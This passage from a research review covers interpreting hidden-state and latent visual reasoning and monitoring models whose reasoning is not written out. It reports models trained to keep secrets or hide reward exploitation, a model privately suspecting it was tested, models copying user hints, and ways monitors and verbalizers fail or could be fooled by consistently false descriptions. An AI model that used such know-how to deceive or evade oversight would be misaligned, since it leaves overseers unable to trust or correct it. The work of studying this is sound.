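| Neo and colleagues, logit lens | LLaVA-1.5 | The top word is the object's label | 23.7% of object tokens, at the best layer | Best around layer 26 of 33 |
| Fan and colleagues, input vocabulary | LLaVA-1.5 and similar open models | The object's label is among the closest words | About 10% of object tokens | 2% at the input, about 10% after layer 7 |
| Krojer and colleagues, LatentLens | 15 open models | Any of five words is related to the picture | 68% of random tokens | Mostly 60% to 85% at every layer in the nine models they trained |

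Among six models that other groups had trained, the rate ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D down to 33–35% for two larger models. Much of that shortfall came from a flaw in the method. A few stored text states were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that rescaling each dimension of the vectors removes these false neighbours. After rescaling, the rate stays between roughly 50% and 80% at every layer in the three models with the largest drops.

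When an image token enters the language model, it is usually most similar to the model's representations of text in the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. This agrees with what Fan and colleagues inferred from the vectors' lengths. It would also explain why the older methods do badly on early layers, since they compare the token with the model's input or output vocabulary and it resembles neither at that stage.

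### How the words change by layer

Veikherman and colleagues found that the layer at which a picture's contents become legible depends heavily on the model and on the attribute, such as colour or shape. The kinds of words that LatentLens finds also change a little across layers. In the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, colours made up 5% to 6% of the words in early layers and about 3% in late ones.

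The method used to read an image token can affect the result more than the layer does. On a patch of a church tower, the logit lens gave some sensible words only at a late layer, while LatentLens gave accurate descriptions throughout. Someone using only the logit lens might have concluded that the model didn't recognise the tower until late in its processing, even though the information was there from the start.

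### Splitting tokens into features

A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into many separate features, so it can describe a token that holds several things at once. For a hidden state *x*, it computes a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *x* from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b)

x̂ = W_dec · f + c

Loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few features. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

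Researchers can apply an autoencoder trained on text directly to image tokens, so they don't have to label new features. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2B and trained only the projector between them. In early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed image tokens poorly and used many features at once. Both measures improved until around layer 18 of 26, then levelled off. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether any of the three strongest features in a picture matched something in it, and the match rate rose steeply towards the same layers.

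The apparent conflict with LatentLens, which finds readable tokens from the input onwards, may arise because each autoencoder had learned only the text states of its own layer. If an image token at layer 2 resembles text at layer 12, the layer-2 autoencoder will handle it badly even though the token contains a lot of information.

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found late alignment in Gemma but not in Llama-3.1-8B. They then added the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss, so that the projector learned to produce tokens the text features could describe. The strongest features then matched the picture about three times as often. The smallest model did slightly worse on standard tests, while Llama improved on most of them. Developers could therefore make image tokens easier to read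 with little loss in performance.

A feature's label may correctly name an object in the image even when the feature appears on a token over a different part of the image. With CLIP as the encoder for Gemma-2-2B, 20% of the strongest object features appeared on a token over the right object, compared with 93% for DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. An overseer who wanted to know which of two people on a screen the model had recognised would need an encoder like DINOv2.

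Researchers can also use autoencoders to change what a model detects in an image. When Kravets and colleagues added the direction for "cat" to the tokens over a running dog, their model described a running cat. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) likewise changed LLaVA-NeXT's output by editing its features. Such edits are better evidence that a feature affects a model's output than a plausible label is.

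The alternative is to train an autoencoder on pictures as well as text. An early example, *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), used 131,072 features at one layer of a LLaVA-NeXT model. Training on pictures can be necessary. In *SAE-V* (2025), a text-trained autoencoder failed to find sparse features in Chameleon-7B, probably because its training included no image tokens. But the new features need labels, and a feature that responds to pictures of dogs might stand for dogs, a breed or something dogs do. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), autoencoders trained on image tokens also reconstruct their inputs less accurately than text-only ones, so they leave more of each token unexplained.

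### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Suppose a traffic light is red and the model answers that it is green. Veikherman and colleagues wanted to know how often the image tokens contain the correct information in such cases. At each layer, their probe measures the fraction of competing words that the correct word outranks in the logit lens. If "red" ranks above eight of ten other colours, the token scores 0.8. A classifier then combines the scores from all layers.

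The probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It found the correct information in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. After allowing for the probe's own mistakes, the researchers estimated that the shares were at least 77.5% and 61.0%. A monitor that detected correct information, such as "red," in the image tokens and predicted that the model would act on it would have been wrong in all these cases.

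The probe also relied on information that a monitor would often lack: which object the question was about, where that object was, and which answers were possible. LatentLens doesn't need this information, but Krojer and colleagues have not studied whether what it reads in the tokens affects what a model does. Their results give reason for caution, since models with DINOv2 wrote much worse captions than the others even though their tokens were about as readable.

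### Tokens that a model generates

All these methods read tokens that come from a picture, so a researcher can check whether the word fits the patch. A latent visual token generated during reasoning has no patch to check. LatentLens always returns the closest of its 3 million phrases, even if none fits, so a result like "large tower with clocks" for such a token may or may not be accurate.

LatentLens is also limited by its phrases, which describe scenes. Nearly half of the words it finds are nouns. Generated latents come after the question, so they could encode a comparison, a decision or part of a plan, and a collection of picture descriptions has no good match for these. Krojer and colleagues suggest applying their method to latent reasoning in the future but haven't tested this use.

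Training may have the largest effect on how interpretable image tokens are. When Krojer and colleagues trained a projector only to help a model answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%, and the remaining words were mostly generic, such as "upper" and "background". Many latent reasoning systems finish training similarly, with rewards for short answers and no target for the latents.

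Direct attempts to read generated latents have had poor results so far, including those by Li, Chen and colleagues on Monet and by Viveiros and colleagues on several systems. *Render-of-Thought* (2026) turns written reasoning into pictures of text and trains latents to match them. Its latents become almost identical after a certain point. The paper suggests that the model has finished the main reasoning by then, but the latents could equally have collapsed, as happened in other systems.

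Some developers instead add a way to read the latents. *Sketch-in-Latents* (2025) trains latents to reproduce the visual content of intermediate sketches, so a reader can at least compare the two. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) adds a decoder that turns visual latents into pictures. One network translates the latents into the codes of an existing image generator, which then produces the sketch. The decoder learned from the features of real sketches, so it may produce a plausible picture even from a latent that means little.

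The model in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) produces a visual latent whenever its reasoning refers to part of the picture, and a decoder marks the corresponding region. When the model counts objects, for example, the decoder can mark each one in turn. Training on correct regions makes these latents readable. But the marked region never goes back into the model, so a correct region doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

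An overseer could check any such decoder by moving latents from one problem to another, as Guo and colleagues did with MVH. If inserting latents from a different maze made both the decoded route and the model's answer match that maze, the decoded picture would be evidence about the model's reasoning.

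## Translating latent reasoning into text

Translating hidden states into text helps an overseer only if those states hold reasoning that affects the answer. Most latent visual tokens don't meet this condition. The latents in Coconut and CODI, which learn from written solutions, do better, but only on some tasks.

### Whether there is anything to translate

One test is to cut the latent phase short. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B to use six latents, then made them answer after zero to five. On the logic puzzles in ProsQA and PrOntoQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latents, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. On the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, every model needed at least some of its latents.

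Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a similar split when they removed all the latents from GPT-2 models. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used a fairer comparison because their model had practised answering without latents. They trained one CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B to answer immediately, after latents, or after written reasoning.

| Study and model | Task | With latents | Without latents |
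|---|---|---|---|
| Aswal and colleagues, Coconut | GSM8K | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Aswal and colleagues, CODI | GSM8K | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Aswal and colleagues, Coconut | ProsQA | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Aswal and colleagues, CODI | ProsQA | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Cywiński and colleagues, CODI | GSM8K | 41.6% | 36.7% |
| Cywiński and colleagues, CODI | MultiArith (arithmetic) | 83.3% | 67.8% |
| Cywiński and colleagues, CODI | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 66.9% | 67.2% |

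Training a model to answer without latents greatly affects how much it loses when they are removed. Coconut lost 28 points on GSM8K when Aswal and colleagues removed its latents. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a Coconut version of GPT-2 to answer in three ways, including without latents, it did 0.3 points better without them. Their CODI version of Llama also did better without latents, by 2.4 points, while Cywiński and colleagues had found that latents added 4.9 points on the same base model. So it isn't clear that latents add much to what these models could learn to do in a single pass.

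A model can use its latents even if it could manage without them. Aswal and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on one problem and inserted its latents from a second. On arithmetic, inserting all of the latents moved Coconut's and CODI's output towards the answer to the second problem more than any other replacement did. On ProsQA, inserting them had no effect. These models' latents therefore contain something to translate in arithmetic, but probably very little in logic puzzles or everyday questions.

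### An arithmetic problem through the logit lens

A Coconut or CODI latent comes from the last layer, so applying the logit lens to it means carrying out the output step that the model skipped. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example from Coconut on GPT-2. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution has three steps:

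10 × 3 = 30

5 × 8 = 40

30 + 40 = 70

The model answered 70 without writing any of these steps. The table shows what the lens gives at each position in the latent phase. The model feeds the first six vectors back in as inputs, while the seventh is the output just before the phase ends.

| Vector | Top-ranked token | Others in the top three | Matching part of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker that precedes answers | 3, 10 | The numbers in 10 × 3 |
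| 2 | 30 | 20 | The result of 10 × 3 |
| 3 | A marker that ends a text | "whereas" | None |
| 4 | The answer marker | 5, 8 | The numbers in 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 | The result of 5 × 8 |
| 6 | The answer marker | 30 | A number in 30 + 40 |
| 7 | 70 | 74 | The final answer |

This is a compressed version of the written solution, without the operations. The lens rarely shows plus or times signs in these models, so the reader has to infer that 3 and 10 make 30 by multiplication. The reader also has to decide which numbers to ignore. That is easy here because the solution is already known.

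To find out how typical the example is, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that searches the top ten tokens at each position for a correct solution in which the inputs to each step appear before its result. Taking inputs from either the question or the latents, the program found one for 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, and for 65% to 71% with the other three models. When the inputs had to come from the latents, the rate fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the others, which mostly store only results.

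With ten tokens at every position, a search might find almost any solution by chance. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length. They found at least one of those five solutions only 2% to 8% of the time, so the latents contain information about the right problem.

An overseer wouldn't normally have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried a method that proposes a step for each latent and tests it by changing the question. If the second vector holds 10 × 3, changing the number of crosswords from 3 to 4 should change the 30 to 40. They made three such changes for each step, on 460 problems with suitable numbers. For Coconut on GPT-2, they recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when they required at least one of the three changes to have the expected effect, and for 67% when they required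 all three to.

The method did much worse on wrong answers, by up to 62 points. An overseer would most want an explanation in those cases. Its recovery rate for Coconut's chains was also up to 49 points lower on Llama-3.2-1B than on GPT-2, even though Llama-3.2-1B is still a very small model.

### Whether the decoded numbers affect the answer

Cywiński and colleagues went further and changed the latents. In one of their problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The lens showed 8 at the third latent and 16 at the fifth.

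They wrote 20 templates like this one, filled them with different numbers, and replaced one latent at a time with an average of latents from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when the other problems had the same intermediate result. When they had a different one, replacing the third or fifth latent lowered accuracy notably, but replacing any other latent made no difference.

Sometimes the model gave the answer that followed from the inserted number. This happened in only a minority of cases, probably because the question still contained the original numbers, but much more often than with a random vector. The researchers also blurred those original numbers by averaging activations over many versions of the question, which left the model almost unable to answer. Restoring the latents raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact problem. Latents from other problems with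 the same intermediate results worked equally well.

This is good evidence that the two latents store the numbers the lens finds in them. But it comes from simple templates with exactly two intermediate results, and the latents often held the right numbers even when the answer was wrong. Longer calculations may be harder to read. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tracks when each intermediate value becomes readable in CODI. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, it found such values in tasks with fewer than three steps.

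Without this kind of intervention, readable numbers are weak evidence that the model uses them. Aswal and colleagues trained a model on Coconut's schedule but gave it fixed pause tokens in place of latents, so it couldn't pass a hidden state from one step to the next. Using the lens, they found correct intermediate results at its pause tokens more often than in CODI's latents. Yet removing the pause tokens lowered its GSM8K accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI. The amount of readable content in a latent therefore doesn't indicate how much the model relies on it.

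The logit lens probably works on these models because they learned their latents from written solutions. *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI* tested a version of the lens with a small trained correction for each layer. Corrections trained on CODI's latents did worse than those trained on ordinary text, which suggests the latents are still close to text in form. Cywiński and colleagues, as well as Dilgren and Wiegreffe, warn that models with a weaker tie to language could be much harder to read this way.

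### Verbalizers that learn from known answers

The logit lens produces single tokens, so it is better suited to reading arithmetic than plans or motives. A trained verbalizer can describe a hidden state in whole sentences, but someone first has to decide what counts as a correct description.

SIM-CoT takes its targets from written solutions. Ferreira and colleagues keep its decoder after training and use it to turn new latents into written steps. For Carmen's first latent, the decoder should write 10 × 3 = 30. The decoder isn't given the question, so it can't solve the problem by itself. But it generates each token using the ones it has already written, so after writing 10 × 3, it can work out the 30 itself. A correct result therefore doesn't prove that the latent contained it. The decoder is also trained to produce the reference solution, and the model may solve a new problem differently.

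*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about pictures. It trains the model to produce both the answer and a written chain of thought from the same latents. The model can then produce an explanation on request, but it is again unclear whether the explanation describes the computation or only resembles the training examples.

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced a more flexible approach, LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. They used conversations in which a hidden instruction told an assistant to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. Each training example pairs activations from a conversation with a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and an answer based on the instruction.

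Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After an early layer, the software adds the activation *v* to the oracle's own hidden state *h* at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

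h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It trains on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a film review is positive), and predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The last task needs no labels, so developers can make as many examples of it as they like.

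Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals, so an overseer would still get a wrong answer about four times out of five. In another test, a model follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

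Oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, so their answers don't show when they are guessing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the question could raise or lower scores by about 10%. On a test question about bypassing electronic locks, one of their oracles explained the assistant's answer with an invented and unrelated point about memorable brand names.

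*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of the problems with activation oracles to their training data, including the LatentQA conversations and the token-prediction task. It proposes using better conversations, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers and positions at once. It predicts that a better unsupervised task would help more, but nobody has found one yet.

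### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a method that needs no known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model they read. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor receives only *z* and tries to rebuild *h*. Training minimises the error:

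Loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Anthropic reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation and 1 if it is perfect:

Fraction of variance explained = 1 − Loss / average of |h − h̄|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

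Without preparation, the verbalizer would write nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Anthropic therefore first has Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. Training both models on these guesses brings their score to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, in some cases before any plausible cue in the prompt. This led Anthropic to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than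 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never said so.

But the descriptions contain many false details. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme of a text were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. They can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no equivalent way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

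The method is also slow. Each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so Anthropic considers it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Latent reasoning would reduce this problem because there would be far fewer steps to read.

### Whether the description is a guess

The main objection to trained verbalizers is that they are capable language models, so they can produce a sensible description without finding it in the activation. A verbalizer might recover the topic of the conversation and guess what a model would typically think about it. The guess would often be right for an ordinary model and wrong for one with an unusual motive, the case an overseer cares about most.

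*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether these methods reveal anything beyond the original text by giving the verbalizer that text instead of the activations. On some of the standard tests, the activations added nothing that the verbalizer couldn't get from the text, so good scores on those tests don't show that a method can read information beyond what the text provides.

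A stricter control uses facts that appear nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, which included details such as each person's favourite food and sport. They took activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked an oracle about that person's favourite food. The oracle was trained on the original model, before that model was trained on the biographies, so the oracle's own training couldn't have supplied the answer.

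Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of the information the models could give. But the activations may not have contained all of that information, and in an earlier version of the test even probes reached only 25%. Oracles pass this control in that they read some information from the activations, but they aren't reliable enough for anyone to trust a single answer.

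Anthropic's autoencoders passed a looser version of this test. Researchers there trained Haiku 3.5 on fictional research about flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the flaws, and sometimes named the fictional study, although its own training data contained neither. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained this information, and it could have drawn on them once an activation suggested the subject. This matters less for auditing, where any way of uncovering the hidden information is useful, than for deciding whether the descriptions reflect what the activation contains.

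Reconstruction was supposed to keep the descriptions accurate, because a false description should make the activation harder to rebuild. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by asking Claude for false statements instead of its usual guesses. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

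Training removed useless content. When every initial guess ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. But a false statement can survive because it may still vary with the text in a way that the reconstructor learns to use. Much of the score comes from a small part of the description. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph, which concerns the last token, still explained 67% of the variance.

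*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out this kind of error. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The score would be the same, but a person who took the words at face value would be wrong every time. When Anthropic paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly, so it found little sign of private codes. Those checks rule out many codes that depend on exact wording, but a consistently false description could survive a paraphrase.

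Denamganaï also tested whether a language model could use the autoencoder's descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two details changed. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the model scored 12% with descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with those for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself, 19% with text from an activation oracle, and at most 7% with the logit lens. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they seem to capture the subject but lose the details.

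Interventions provide the best evidence for autoencoders. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The next line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This result alone is modest evidence, because adding a mouse-related vector might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned.

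Another of their experiments avoids that problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The description had evidently captured something that influenced the model's choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't recur on Anthropic's public service.

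Activation oracles have no reconstructor, so a researcher can't edit an answer and turn it back into an activation. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles don't let researchers check a hypothesis through targeted interventions. The patching experiments that Cywiński and colleagues ran for the logit lens are stronger than either of Anthropic's, because the researchers replaced a specific number and could predict the new answer exactly.

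### Applying trained verbalizers to latent reasoning

Karvonen and colleagues, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and Denamganaï worked with ordinary models that write text. Only the logit lens, its trained variants and SIM-CoT's decoder have been used much on latent reasoning models, and those models are small and mostly do arithmetic.

iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes an oracle trained on the latents of a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B. The oracle's readings were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it tended to give the final answer, such as 72, because its training tasks had all involved the final answer and it had learned to predict little else. These are rough notes on one experiment, but the same problem applies generally. Training an oracle to explain a latent step requires examples with correct explanations, and nobody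 has those for reasoning that was never written down.

Autoencoders don't need correct explanations, since they can train on any activation. They still need Claude's initial guesses, which summarise the text up to a given token. At a latent step, the only text is the question, so the guesses would train the verbalizer to describe the question. Reinforcement learning would then have to add the reasoning without any examples of it. The results on Qwen suggest that training wouldn't reliably replace a wrong description with a right one if the wrong one was good enough to reconstruct the activation.

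Developers could first test a verbalizer on latents with known contents, such as the third and fifth latents in Cywiński and colleagues' problems. If it couldn't report an 8 and a 16 there, or if its report didn't change when someone swapped the numbers, there would be little reason to believe what it wrote about a plan.

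## What monitors detect when there is no written reasoning

Predicting whether a model's behaviour has some property may be enough for an overseer, even without a translation of the model's reasoning. A monitor can try to make that prediction directly from hidden states. In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues published the most systematic test of this so far, comparing four versions of Llama-3.2-1B: one that answers immediately, one that reasons in writing, and two that reason in hidden states, trained with CODI and SIM-CoT.

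### A test based on hints

The researchers used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and everyday-knowledge questions from ECQA. They added the correct answer to each question, presented as the user's opinion. The monitor had to detect when the model's answer came from this hint. Similar situations arise in practice when a prompt contains a leaked answer, a planted instruction or a belief the user would like confirmed.

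If the user suggests 18 and the model answers 18, it may have copied the hint or worked out the answer itself. The only way to tell is a counterfactual run, in which the model answers the same question without the hint. If *y*₁ is the answer with the hint and *y*₀ the answer without it, the label is:

Y = 1 if y₁ = hint and y₀ ≠ hint; otherwise Y = 0

The monitor receives only the run with the hint, as it would in real use. The researchers need the run without the hint only to grade the monitor.

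Wrong hints would have made the test too easy. Without a hint, the latent reasoning models' answers matched a randomly chosen wrong answer less than 1% of the time on GSM8K and less than 10% of the time on ECQA. An answer that matched a wrong hint would therefore almost always have come from the hint, and a monitor could detect this just by comparing the answer with the hint.

Not all the models used hints at first. A correct hint raised the accuracy of the model that answers immediately from 25.5% to 47.5% on GSM8K, but lowered CODI's from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on a mixture of questions with and without hints. Afterwards, CODI scored 94.5% with the hint and 54.4% without it. They also saved versions of the models during fine-tuning to compare them at many rates of hint use.

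### The monitors

The simplest monitor flags every answer that matches the hint. It catches every real case, but it also flags answers that the model would have given anyway. Suppose the fine-tuned CODI model answers 1,000 questions and the hint never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The model gets 544 questions right either way, 401 right only with the hint, and 55 wrong both times. The monitor flags all 401 real cases and 544 of the other 599. For a monitor that only gives a yes or a no, AUROC is the average of the true positive and true negative rates:

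AUROC = (401/401 + 55/599) / 2 ≈ 0.55

This is barely above chance, so a useful monitor needs some other evidence.

The other monitors use more information:

- A prompted model, Qwen3-14B, reads the question, the hint and the written reasoning. Its instructions are to look for reasoning that fails to justify the hinted answer. It has no training examples.
- A fine-tuned reader is a language model that learns from labelled examples. It sees the question, the hint and whatever text the model produced. For latent reasoning, that is only the answer, unless the researchers add a translation of the latents from the logit lens or from SIM-CoT's decoder.
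- A probe learns from the same kind of labels but takes in the hidden states at the answer tokens.

For each of six layers, the probe computes a weighted sum over those tokens:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × (v · aᵢ), with w = softmax(q · a)

Here *a*ᵢ is the hidden state at token *i*. The learned vector *v* measures how strongly that state indicates hint use, and *q* sets the token's weight. The probe combines the six scores into one.

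### How well each monitor did

The table gives each monitor's average AUROC. (Ferreira and colleagues report averages for new data, along with the change from the original data. These figures are the difference between the two, so rounding may put them off by 0.01.)

| Task | Monitor | No reasoning | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Answer matches hint | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
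| GSM8K | Prompted model | – | 0.88 | – | – |
| GSM8K | Fine-tuned reader, visible text | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | Fine-tuned reader, logit-lens text added | – | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GSM8K | Fine-tuned reader, decoder text added | – | – | – | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECQA | Answer matches hint | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| ECQA | Prompted model | – | 0.67 | – | – |
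| ECQA | Fine-tuned reader, visible text | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ECQA | Fine-tuned reader, logit-lens text added | – | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| ECQA | Fine-tuned reader, decoder text added | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| ECQA | Probe | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Probes most consistently performed best. On GSM8K, a monitor limited to visible text scored 0.11 lower when the reasoning moved into latents, and a probe recovered nearly all of that loss. The main exception is SIM-CoT on ECQA, where the probe was no better than the readers. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model reasons in text.

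The fine-tuned reader did surprisingly well without seeing any reasoning. It was given only the question, the hint and the answer, so it probably learned which questions were too hard for the model and treated a right answer to one of them as a sign of copying. The probes may partly do the same, since the experiment doesn't separate hint use from difficulty. If so, we can infer less from the scores about detecting other kinds of misbehaviour, because a task's difficulty is little help in detecting sabotage.

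The probes also depended mostly on the token that contained the answer, so they were hardly monitoring the latent reasoning. Probes limited to the reasoning steps could still detect some hint use. On GSM8K, these probes did better on latents than a monitor that read the logit-lens text, but mostly worse than one that read written reasoning.

### When the reasoning contradicts the answer

Written reasoning was much more useful on GSM8K than on ECQA because it often contradicted a copied answer. In one case, the model calculated 16 / 20 × 100 = 80 and then gave the hinted answer, 60. On average, the result of the last calculation differed from the answer in 79% of cases where the hint changed the answer, and in 4% of other cases.

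On ECQA, the researchers counted a mismatch when the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option. One model reasoned that people use a comforter in the bedroom, then chose "living room". Such mismatches occurred in 26% of hint-driven cases and 7% of others. Everyday questions restrict the possible reasoning less than arithmetic does, so a model can usually write a plausible argument for any option.

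A monitor that looked only for these mismatches would get very different g-mean² scores on the two tasks:

GSM8K: 0.79 × 0.96 = 0.76

ECQA: 0.26 × 0.93 = 0.24

The ECQA score is close to chance. To check that the reader relied on mismatches, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in ECQA's hint-driven cases with reasoning from another question chosen at random. This raised the fine-tuned reader's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

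On GSM8K, the logit lens translated the latents into many numbers and arithmetic symbols, and a monitor given its top ten tokens for each latent did almost as well as one given written reasoning. On ECQA, the translations were mostly fragments and filler such as "typically" and "especially", which didn't help.

SIM-CoT's decoder was little help on either task, even though it writes whole steps rather than the loose tokens the logit lens gives. On GSM8K its equations were well formed but repetitive, and often had no clear connection to the problem. On ECQA it wrote nearly the same sentence for every latent. When asked where the United States keeps its strategic gold reserve, the model answered "Fort Knox", but the decoder's text was about people going on vacation in a house. Training a decoder to explain each latent therefore doesn't guarantee that its output will be useful to a monitor.

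### Applying the monitors to new questions

A developer would train a monitor on one set of cases and then rely on it for others. Ferreira and colleagues tested how well this works with SVAMP (another set of arithmetic problems) and SIQA (questions about social situations).

| New data | Monitor | No reasoning | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Fine-tuned reader, visible text | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
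| SVAMP | Probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| SIQA | Answer matches hint | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| SIQA | Fine-tuned reader, visible text | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| SIQA | Probe | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The arithmetic monitors' scores mostly held steady, although the logit-lens reader for SIM-CoT fell from 0.89 to 0.79. On SIQA, the probe for SIM-CoT was close to chance and did worse than comparing the answer with the hint. The score of the probe for CODI fell by 0.17, ending slightly below that of the probe for written reasoning.

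The lack of text can't fully explain these losses, because the model with no reasoning steps had the best score on SIQA, 0.88. Something about the two latent models seems to make the signal less stable across question sets, but the experiment doesn't show what. This is the study's most worrying result for an overseer, because a probe can look excellent on a developer's existing data and fail on only moderately different data. The developer wouldn't notice the failure without labels for the new data.

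The study covers one model with a billion parameters and one behaviour, which the researchers deliberately trained into it. The written reasoning was short, averaging about three steps on GSM8K and two on ECQA. As Ferreira and colleagues note, earlier work had found that latents aren't needed on everyday questions, so there may have been little reasoning in them to monitor. The results show that latent reasoning doesn't automatically prevent monitoring, but not how a probe would do on a frontier agent that reasons without writing for the equivalent of thousands of tokens.

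### Probes against readers of ordinary text

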